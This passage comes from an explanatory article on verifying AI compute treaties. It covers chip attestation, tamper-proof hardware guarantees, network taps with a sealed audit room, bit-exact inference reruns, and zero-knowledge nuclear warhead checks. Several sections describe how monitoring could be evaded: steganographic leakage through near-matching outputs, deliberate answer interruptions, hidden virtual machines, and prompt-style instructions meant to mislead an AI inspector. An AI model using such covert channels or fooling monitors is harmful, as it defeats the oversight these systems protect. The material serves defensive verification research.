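But these services answer users' requests, while most proposed agreements concern training. A large training run is spread over thousands of chips, and the protected area has to cover all of them. In spring 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server. Gloria Z wrote a year later that protection for AI chips was advancing but still less mature than protection for ordinary processors.

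Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that protected servers do not resolve the privacy problem for encrypted messages. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes recent break-ins at two smaller providers of these services and attributes them to software faults and a bypassed protection, not to a failure of the protected hardware. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers use, and volunteers have found most of the reported problems. A government inspectorate could afford better auditors, but they would have to check the same complicated software.

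### What an inspector would have to trust

Anyone who controls the chip maker's certifying keys could produce a valid attestation for any software, without having the chip. A valid signature therefore proves only that the maker, or someone else with its keys, issued the certificate. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the scheme to accept.

The chip also has to resist attacks by its owner. Researchers have published both physical and software-only attacks on chips of this kind. The technology was meant mainly to keep out dishonest system administrators, and it relied on locked cages and cameras to stop anyone else. But in a treaty inspection, the suspected cheat may own the building. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed Nvidia's version, Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became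 known in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features. Updates can fix some flaws, so an inspector would have to reject attestations from outdated firmware. But hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could check the transistors in Kütt and Glaser's Apple IIe one by one, but an H100 has about 80 billion, far too many to check that way.

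The measurement must also cover everything that affects the result. If it leaves out a start-up setting that turns the compliance log on or off, the attestation will look the same either way, which recreates the hidden-switch problem in software. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised gaps like this in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. The measurement also describes only how the machine started, so somebody who later exploits a flaw in the operating system could alter the program without changing the measurement. To reduce this risk, designers remove everything the machine doesn't need, including remote login.

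The inspector reads source code, but the chip measures the program built from it. A reproducible build connects the two, because anyone who builds the program from the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, and so an identical fingerprint. Gloria Z says this is not yet normal practice. Many companies use an outside build service that certifies the result, which adds another party to trust. AI companies may also refuse to show inspectors their source code. They could keep the model's weights secret and disclose only the program that uses them, but it is unclear whether inspectors could judge the program properly without the weights.

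Even if the protected area works perfectly, observers can still see the timing and volume of traffic, which can help identify users. Similarly, the length of a measurement could reveal how radioactive a warhead was.

### The missing one per cent

Suppose an inspector has solved all of these problems and every attestation is genuine. The operator might still be doing other work. Gloria Z illustrates this with a data centre of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If 1 per cent of that capacity is unaccounted for, the hidden work proceeds at

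10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations a second

The strict threshold in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed is 10^24 operations. Reaching it would take

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Real training runs rarely use their chips at full speed. At half speed, the hidden run would take 232 days. But 1 per cent of the chips at a site with 100,000 would finish the run in 12 days at full speed.

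The accounting would also have to be very accurate. Over a year, the 10,000 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so a run of 10^24 would use only 0.3 per cent of the site's capacity. Ordinary faults and idle time could easily account for more than that, so an inspector who found such a gap would not have good grounds to accuse anyone or to rule out a hidden run.

A cheat could hide computing capacity without falsifying an attestation. The hidden capacity could be 100 undeclared chips, or a second virtual machine on the same hardware as an honest one. The two virtual machines are isolated from each other, so the honest one would produce a true attestation that contains no information about the other. The nuclear inspectors had the same trouble confirming that declarations were complete.

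Baker and colleagues suggest a remedy based on secure boot, a feature that stops a chip from starting any system software that lacks an approved signature. If the approved software issued a certificate for every job, the operator couldn't simply leave some out. Secure boot would have to be permanent, and any tampering with it would have to leave traces that random inspections could find.

Chips also have counters that record how many operations they perform. These could help the inspector check that the declared jobs account for all the computation, but researchers have shown that such counters can reveal secrets from inside the protected area. More precise accounting could therefore weaken the information barrier. The inspector could instead rerun a random sample of declared jobs to see whether the operator had exaggerated their size to hide other work. The inspector could also demand a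 calculation with a deadline so short that a chip could meet it only if the declared model were already in its memory. Gloria Z finds these methods promising but lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

### Chips that refuse

Attestation can prove what software a chip ran, but it can't stop the owner from running something else. Some researchers therefore want to build enforcement into the hardware. The best-known proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

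A FlexHEG has two parts, a small "guarantee processor" and a sealed enclosure that surrounds both the processor and the AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and everything else, with access to all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. Its design would be public, which is easier than publishing the design of the AI chip. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

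The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation. They could also enforce rules, such as by blocking unlicensed large training runs. The chips might stop working unless they received a firmware update every three months. Depending on the configuration, either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could change the rules.

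Ansari describes a more drastic design in which thousands of small off-switches are spread across the chip, and each needs a regularly renewed licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The main objection is political, since whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues propose a milder version in which the inspected party grants its own licences and the inspector monitors them. The inspector would learn of every licensed chip but could not turn any off.

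Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would still matter for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if it started in January 2027, it would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent.

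Adding parts to existing chips would be faster. A modified network card could act as the guarantee processor, because it already handles the traffic between servers. But an owner could detach an added part more easily than a built-in one. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed the design as needing research and development.

### Whose chip maker?

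The best argument for starting with attestation is that customers already pay for it. Gloria Z points out that an inspector would make almost the same checks that a private AI app makes before it sends a message. Governments could therefore add a compliance rule to systems that companies have their own reasons to build and repair, rather than persuade them to install expensive equipment with no commercial use. Outsiders could also run the checks, for instance to confirm that a government was not misusing AI for surveillance. Attestation takes far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls prohibitive by comparison. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough to begin verifying commercial AI of low or medium sensitivity.

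That is convincing for a company that wants to satisfy its customers or its own country's regulator, but much less so for rival states. Harack warns against relying on current systems if the United States or China seriously tried to break them. Ansari's September study found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself. Commercial demand alone will not close this gap, because customers gain little from protection against such an opponent.

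The chip maker's nationality adds another problem. A Chinese inspector at an American data centre using Nvidia chips would have to trust that the US government could never get Nvidia to vouch for a false attestation. An American inspector would have the same doubt about Huawei's chips in China. If the Chinese site used American chips, the American inspector might trust the signatures, but China would worry about hidden leaks and off-switches. In each case, either authentication or certification depends on a company under the other side's control.

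In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie take such fears seriously, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the rivals could design the security hardware together and justify every choice to each other, as the American and Russian specialists did with AVNG. Alternatively, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also make its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

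The two sides would still have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing and imaging. If n devices are doctored and the inspectors sample a share p, the chance of picking at least one doctored device is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of detection is 63 per cent for 1,000 doctored devices but less than 10 per cent for 100. Sampling would therefore offer some protection against large-scale secret training, which needs many chips, but very little against the theft of a model's weights, for which a single doctored device might be enough.

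A joint design would probably be the most trustworthy, but it would take the longest, and millions of existing chips would not have it. In the meantime, attestations between rivals could support other evidence but couldn't replace it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid the need for shared trust in chips.

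## Network taps and a sealed audit room

Naci Cankaya, that paper's lead author, works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has also drafted a complete monitoring system around the device. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that the thirty-year search for jointly trusted nuclear electronics is a warning because it succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A saboteur can also alter a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope would probably miss. Cankaya therefore thinks the field should put much less effort into chips that both sides can trust.

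In the proposed system, each side brings its own computers, trusts only those, and checks everything the other side's computers send out. The two sides need to agree only on simple optical parts that contain no electronics and on how to guard the building. The system would still be an information barrier, because the inspector would learn only whether a sample of jobs complied.

Cankaya assumes that the operator may be colluding with the host government to break the rules, and that the inspector may be trying to steal the operator's models. The design therefore treats the operator and the host government as one party and does nothing to keep the operator's records from that government.

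It also assumes that a cheat wants to stay hidden. Such a cheat has no reason to break the rules if

P × C > G

where P is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. If getting caught would cost twenty times the gain, any chance of detection above 5 per cent is enough. Inspectors can then check small random samples and don't have to make every violation physically impossible. The argument is weaker if a state expects one secret training run to give it a decisive lead, because G could then exceed any penalty.

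### One request, from the user to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a rental contract. The request reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. On its way to the AI chips, it passes through a network tap, a device that copies the data travelling along a cable. The tap copies packets, the small bundles in which networks carry data, without identifying which ones belong to the request. The contract is mixed in with file transfers, staff logins and other people's conversations. The chatbot's answer leaves through the same tap.

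The tap calculates a commitment for each group of packets, and only these commitments leave the site. The operator receives a copy of the commitments and recalculates them from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else. This check is essential because the inspector relies on the tap, which handles every user's unencrypted data. Cankaya calls the arrangement a "dealbreaker" unless the operator can confirm exactly what enters and leaves such a device.

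The operator keeps the plain record, including the contract and the answer, and a list of what each commitment covers. The nuclear barriers erased their measurements within minutes, but the operator has to store everything for as long as the agreement requires. For a site with 100,000 chips, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the total at up to 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Those figures assume very wasteful storage, so the real amount could be far smaller.

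Some weeks later, the inspector picks commitments at random, and one of them covers the contract. The operator can't substitute a harmless record, because it wouldn't match the commitment. The operator therefore sends the real record to the audit room, a sealed area inside the same data centre. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The groups come from different suppliers and run different software, but all receive the same data.

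Each group first checks that the record matches the commitment. It then reruns the same model on the contract to see whether it gives the same answer, and finally tests whether the job complied with the rules. The verdict leaves the room only if the groups agree, and nobody at the inspectorate reads the contract. If the job complied, the message can repeat the commitment. If it broke the rules, the message can identify the suspicious commitments without revealing their contents.

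The process can also stop early. If the operator can't produce a matching record, it fails the inspection. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate if the computers disagree, and no verdict is released. The inspector's computer could be rigged to disagree in order to leak one bit of secret information, so the parties would agree in advance on how many such disagreements to tolerate.

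Cankaya cites two nuclear barriers, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for the audit room. But the makers of those barriers had to persuade both sides to accept one machine. Duplicating the check is easier with AI records because digital copies are exact, so computers that haven't been tampered with should reach identical results, whereas two detectors pointed at the same warhead would record slightly different counts.

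### Glass, one-way links and cleaned signals

Three kinds of optical equipment control what each side can see and send.

A splitter divides the light in a glass fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. The simplest type is made of fibres whose cores are fused together. It has no electronics to hide a switch in, and either side can examine it under a microscope or send it to a laboratory.

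One-way links let the inspector send requests into the audit room, but nothing can come back along the same fibre. Each fibre has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. The American plutonium system of 2000 used optical fibres in much the same way.

A rigged transmitter could send a correct commitment but hide a second message in the exact timing or colour of the outgoing light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's equipment receives the signal, converts it to electricity and sends it out again as new light pulses on its own schedule. The operator could change the message in the process, so another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device for comparison.

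The operator could also hide messages in ordinary internet traffic. For example, each connection uses a port number that the sender can choose from about 28,000 values, enough to carry nearly 15 bits. The tap overwrites such numbers. The replacements must be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack connections, but if one side picked them, it could use them to send its own messages. Both sides therefore generate random numbers, commit to them, reveal them, and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chooses at random.

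Even the commitments could leak information if they covered too little text, because the inspector could guess the contents, as with a punched card that had no random filler. A chatbot produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so a commitment to a single token with nothing unpredictable added would be easy to crack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could try about 5 × 10^20 possibilities in a month. That is enough to guess passages of almost seven tokens if about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point. The paper suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message or calculating one commitment for many packets.

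### How many jobs to check

Let v be the share of jobs that break the rules. A randomly chosen job is clean with probability 1 − v, so the chance that n random checks all come back clean is

(1 − v)^n

To find the largest share that could plausibly escape notice, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − v) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When v is small, ln(1 − v) is close to −v. This gives

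v ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean checks, the inspector can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of jobs broke the rules. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1 per cent, and after 10,000 it is 0.03 per cent. The total number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one to reach the same percentage.

But in Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.1 per cent is 17 million requests. Sampling would work well against a company that used a banned model for a noticeable part of its business. With 3,000 checks a day, though, the chance of picking any particular request is less than one in five million, so sampling would be nearly useless against someone who asked a permitted model for help with a biological weapon a few dozen times.

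The bound also assumes that every check detects any violation present. If the audit software missed half of the violations, the bound would double to about 6/n. It covers only jobs that left a commitment, so the sample excludes work that bypassed the tap.

The inspector can return to old commitments as long as the operator keeps the records. Cankaya expects this to deter cheats, who would have to fool future audit software as well as today's. This ability to recheck also gives the operator a reason to keep sensitive records longer.

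### Why the rerun must match exactly

Run the same model twice on the same question and the answers may differ slightly, even with the same settings. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can matter:

(a + b) + c ≠ a + (b + c)

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks, and every later token then builds on different text.

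An inspector could accept answers that nearly match, but a cheat could use the tolerance to hide data. Based on earlier research into this kind of leak, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts the room for hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token, even with good statistical checks. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits a second

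At that rate, a cheat could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the cheat controls every answer the data centre produces, but the gap is still much larger than any other left in the design.

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of the apparent randomness has known causes. To repeat a calculation exactly, the inspector needs to know the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last, the batch size, changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra whole number for each step.

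Cankaya tested this on rented Nvidia chips with two widely used, unmodified programs for running language models. Under identical conditions, the results matched to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. Changing the number of other requests in the batch usually altered the result, but changing their text never did. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel calculations add to a total in whatever order they finished. In one of these models, switching to a different routine solved the problem.

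The inspector may not need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and it predicted their results bit for bit. Most of these tests covered separate parts of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, though one covered a full pass through all 36 of its layers. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that imitating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them, which would make it practical only on a very small scale. A random audit might be small enough, since checking 3,000 out of 17 billion requests at 10,000 times the normal cost would add about 0.2 per cent to the site's computing bill. Rerunning long stretches of training this way would be far more expensive.

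The other option is to use fast AI chips without trusting them. A small, simple computer gives the chip the question but not the answer the operator recorded, then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. That way, a tampered chip can't just repeat the recorded answer.

These results suggest that exact reruns are realistic for chatbots and similar services. However, the published tests cover only models answering requests, and many proposed agreements would mainly restrict training.

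### Checking a number and judging a meaning

A successful rerun proves that a particular model gave a particular answer, but not that this was allowed. How hard that is to check depends on the rule.

Some rules can be checked with a simple comparison. If an agreement permits only listed models, the audit computers can check whether a model's fingerprint is on the list. If it limits the amount of computation, they can compare the total with the limit, much as AVNG compared a plutonium mass with a threshold. Computers built by rivals should produce the same results on such checks.

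Cankaya doubts that totals are enough and also wants to check compliance with rules about what people use AI for, such as a ban on fraud or covert influence campaigns. This requires computers to interpret text, and the same request, such as one for fifty versions of a political message, could come from a propaganda office or an ordinary election campaign. Keyword searches would be easy to evade, so Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors. In one existing system, Agentic Witnessing, an AI model reads private files and returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That limits each answer to two bits and, unlike the two lights on the British and Norwegian barrier, allows for an uncertain result.

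An AI inspector can make mistakes, and the text it examines may contain instructions meant to mislead it. Two honest AI inspectors may also disagree about the same conversation, which would block the verdict and start an investigation. Cankaya accepts that some violations will slip through and asks only for a good enough chance of detection with few false alarms. Nobody has yet shown what the detection and false-alarm rates would be for rules about meaning when a state is trying to deceive the inspector.

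Cankaya also wants the audit room to accept new programs as the rules change. After working on AVNG, Luke concluded instead that designers should know exactly what an agreement would measure. Flexibility makes sense for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but the operator would have to examine every new program before letting it read users' conversations, because a program could encode secrets in its choice of verdicts.

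### Six layers of evidence

Cankaya's system builds on 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who divided the checking of large-scale AI into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared jobs took place as described, that those jobs follow the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no secret data centres. A cheat will look for the weakest point, so an inspection system is only about as good as its performance on the task it handles worst.

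After 18 interviews with experts and a review of earlier research, they concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers, each able to cover all four tasks:

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they do | Most detailed view of the work | Rivals may distrust the maker, and flawed chips may need replacing |
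| Network taps | Separate devices copy data moving between chips | Inspectors can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared jobs account for all the work | Inspectors can add them to existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
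| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with many precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | May work without the other side's consent | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The second layer is closest to Cankaya's design, but Baker and colleagues would ideally tap the connections between individual chips. Cankaya's design mainly taps the connections into and out of a larger group, such as a few hundred chips or an entire data centre. These taps are cheaper and easier to install, but the inspector sees less of what happens inside the group. The original tap design could make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but could not prevent the work itself.

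The three layers that rely on people are the least like an information barrier, since an employee knows far more than "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini each list between 287 and 1,254 contributors. Those numbers are from 2024 or earlier, and AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, so a secret project might need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues foresaw this but expected that some managers and maintenance staff would remain.

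The layers would probably be less independent in practice than they appear in the table. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, and a government that controlled a site's guards could interfere with both. But the layers based on people could expose an attempt to defeat the technical ones, because someone has to design a false chip or open a sealed cabinet.

### A room at every site or one shared data centre

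*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, describes a similar process, but the final check takes place in a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. Security features in the operator's chips or devices in its network produce commitments, and the operator later sends the encrypted records to the data centre. Computers there test the records without letting either side see the other's secrets, and the inspector can keep its test questions secret too.

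Cankaya rejects moving confidential data off the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Many operators would probably prefer to keep it there, since one shared building with records from every major AI company would be a very attractive target for spies. But the parties could guard a single building more carefully, and separate audit rooms would give the inspector's computers access to secret data at every site. Cankaya recognises this problem and lists the choice between many rooms and a few shared ones as an open question.

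The audit room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. The inspector's computers there handle model weights and users' data, so even a very small leak could be serious, whereas a few hidden bits leaving the AI chips would rarely matter. The room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make strict protection affordable.

Harack and the other Oxford authors think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that equipment outside the chips might take only months to develop. They also suggest running the chip-based and network-based methods side by side, which seems sensible because a flaw in one wouldn't then defeat both.

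### False alarms

A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the operator can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection no longer deters cheating. But the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya compares this second danger to the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

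Frequent checks make this worse. Suppose a fault spoils one honest rerun in 10,000. An inspector who makes 3,000 checks a day would then see at least one false alarm on about 26 per cent of days, or roughly two days a week. The simple 3/n bound would not apply on those days, because it requires every check to be clean.

Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly beforehand, so that both sides know what ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on steps that end in a finding of either error or cheating. In the sequence Baker and colleagues suggest, the inspector could first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and finally ask the operator to pause the data centre or accept a partial penalty. An operator has better ways to clear its name than a warhead's owner had, because the record still exists and the computers can examine it again. But each step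 may reveal more of the record. Cankaya leaves the details of an investigation to the negotiators.

### Hidden routes and hidden work

The design depends on the tap being the only way for data to leave, but a computer can also leak data through radio waves, sound, heat or its power cable. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block every such route and would aim to keep total leakage below about a thousand bits a second, using filters, enclosures and devices that emit noise. At that rate, stealing a large model would take unreasonably long, but a short, valuable result, such as a password or the answer to a military question, could still get out.

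A cheat could send a message by interrupting an answer at a chosen token and blaming a hardware fault. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine faults a day. If each interruption carried 13 bits, the cheat could send roughly 1,000 bits a day without raising the fault rate.

The inspector therefore needs evidence of what the chips do between tapped messages. Exact reruns can show how much work the declared jobs required. The inspector can also fill a machine's memory with random data and demand pieces of it at short notice. If the machine has replaced some of that data, it has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Reading from its own memory takes around 100 billionths of a second, while fetching from another machine takes at least ten times as long. But Cankaya knew of no demonstration that timing signals across a network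 can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Guards and cameras have to protect all this equipment, and Cankaya assumes they can. The British and Norwegian exercises give some reason for doubt, since even in a single mock storage building, both teams lost sight of the seals they were supposed to watch. A large data centre has far more cables and doors, and technicians constantly replace parts. Cankaya also lists basic questions as open, such as how to install the taps securely and how to supply the audit room with power.

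### Training at several sites

The design is easiest to apply to a chatbot, because the inspector can rerun each request to reproduce the answer. Training is harder to monitor because it takes weeks, and the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another but send little outside. Cankaya would either draw the boundary around all the chips in the training run or tap the much faster internal connections, probably recording only random samples. Engineers are still studying whether splitters work reliably at those speeds.

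A developer might also divide a run among several data centres, each too small to attract attention. *Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately assumes that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency, and concludes that the rules would have to cover small data centres too. Costs would rise because more sites would need taps, guards and audits. If all the sites were declared, however, the data they exchanged would pass through the taps and leave commitments. Each site might also work alone for long periods between exchanges, which could let an inspector rerun one site's share instead of the whole run.

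Secret data centres are a bigger problem, because they have no taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* excludes them from its scope. When a reader objected that the draft system would need trusted tracking of chips, Cankaya agreed. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with help from satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Chips sold before the tracking began would be hard to trace. Satellites could miss a data centre built underground or under water, and a project spread over many small buildings would be harder still to find. Without a solution, even a perfect audit room would show only that the declared sites were complying.

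### What existed by mid-2026

The system was still a proposal in June 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calls the tap "conceptual for now" and tests it only as a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion.

Many of the parts exist separately. Germany's main stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to record trading, and researchers at Rice University have adapted a commercial network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic at high speed. Nobody had yet built a device that does this with functions fixed in its circuitry, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time.

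Exact recomputation is further along, since Cankaya has run the tests and published the software. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying taps and has run early experiments on wiping memory. The audit room, where rival computers would have to produce the same verdict, was only a proposal. Cankaya's second plan is to replace it with zero-knowledge proofs if they come to require little enough computation, so that the inspector's computers would never handle the secret records.

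## Zero-knowledge methods for warheads and for AI workloads

Cankaya's audit room shares a weakness with the nuclear barriers. Machines process secret data, and both sides have to make sure that only the verdict comes out. Zero-knowledge methods try to avoid this by using inspection equipment that never records the secret, so in principle the inspector can look at everything it does record. Cryptographers introduced the idea in the 1980s to prove mathematical statements, and physicists later adapted it to warheads.

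### Marbles and neutrons

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each cup holds 37, she prepares two buckets with 100 − 37 = 63 marbles in each, and Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He would have counted 100 whatever the number was, so he learns nothing about it.

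If the second cup holds only 20 marbles, Alice could try to hide this by putting 80 in one of the buckets. But she has to fill the buckets before Bob chooses how to pair them with the cups. If he pairs them as she hopes, he finds 100 twice. Otherwise he finds 37 + 80 = 117 in one bucket and 20 + 63 = 83 in the other. Alice goes undetected half the time, so her chance of passing five rounds is (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent.

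Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the game to warhead inspection in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A generator sends fast neutrons through the item towards an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts together would form a highly secret shadow picture of the inside. Before the inspection, the inspected party therefore loads each detector with the complement of its expected count, which is the number that brings the total up to what the detector would record with no item in the way.

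Here is an invented example with three detectors, each of which would count 1,000 neutrons if nothing blocked them:

| Detector | Preload | True item adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

The fake has a lighter material in the middle, which lets too many neutrons through to detector 2. Real counts would scatter by about √1,000, or 32, so the true item might produce 1,021, 968 and 1,009. A total of 1,150 exceeds 1,000 by nearly five times the usual scatter, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

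A cheat could prepare a second set of detectors to suit the fake, with a preload of 500 in the middle detector. But the inspector chooses which set to use on the fake and which on a reference warhead. If the inspector swaps the sets, the middle detector shows 1,150 for the fake and 850 for the reference. The cheat again has an even chance of getting caught in each round.

The scatter could also reveal the secret. If the inspected party preloaded detector 2 with exactly 650 counts, only the 350 from the measurement would vary, and the totals would scatter by about 19 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough results could calculate the secret count from that scatter. The inspected party therefore uses neutrons to make the preload too. Both parts then vary as radiation counts naturally do, and the total has the same average and scatter whatever is in the container, so the inspector could have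 generated such numbers without the inspection.

The detectors contain no electronics. Each is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, so new bubbles add to the preload. The Princeton team explains this choice in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM) workshop. A tube that shows the expected total holds no secret, so inspectors can examine it after the measurement, which they normally may not do with an electronic barrier.

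### Metal cubes at Princeton

The 2014 results came from computer simulations. In one, neutrons passed through a ball of tungsten and other materials, and the method detected when lead replaced the tungsten. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tested the method with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it.

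The team first took ten pictures of the reference pattern to work out the preloads, then tested one identical item and four fakes, measuring each ten times and summing the results. With no item in the way, each detector would have collected 1,191 bubbles over the ten runs. The score measures how far the seven detectors' totals were from that number, and a genuine item should score about 7 on average.

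| Item under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The identical item gave a flat result with about the expected scatter, so the inspector would have learned nothing about the pattern. Three of the fakes were obvious. The fourth would have passed if the parties had set the threshold so that only one genuine item in a hundred failed. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold or repeated tests. Using more neutrons would also help, because the difference between two items grows faster than the scatter as the number of neutrons increases.

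Even in this simple set-up, the team had to correct for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs it used for counting, and for differences of a few per cent in the detectors' sensitivity. The experiment used one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, so it showed that the cancellation works but not that the method can recognise a warhead.

### Resonances and a secret foil

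Fast neutrons show shape and density well but distinguish isotopes poorly, so a cheat could replace weapon plutonium with a less valuable material that produces almost the same neutron image. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method that checks isotopes as well as shape.

One zero-knowledge method for warheads uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which the nuclei of each isotope absorb X-rays at a few very precise energies and then re-emit them. A beam containing a broad range of energies passes through the warhead, which removes some of the X-rays at its isotopes' energies. The rest of the beam hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the inspected party. The foil absorbs and re-emits some of the remaining X-rays, and germanium detectors record them. Thick lead shields the detectors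 from radiation coming directly from the warhead.

The height of each peak depends on both the warhead and the foil. Roughly,

peak = beam × share the warhead lets through × share the foil sends to the detectors

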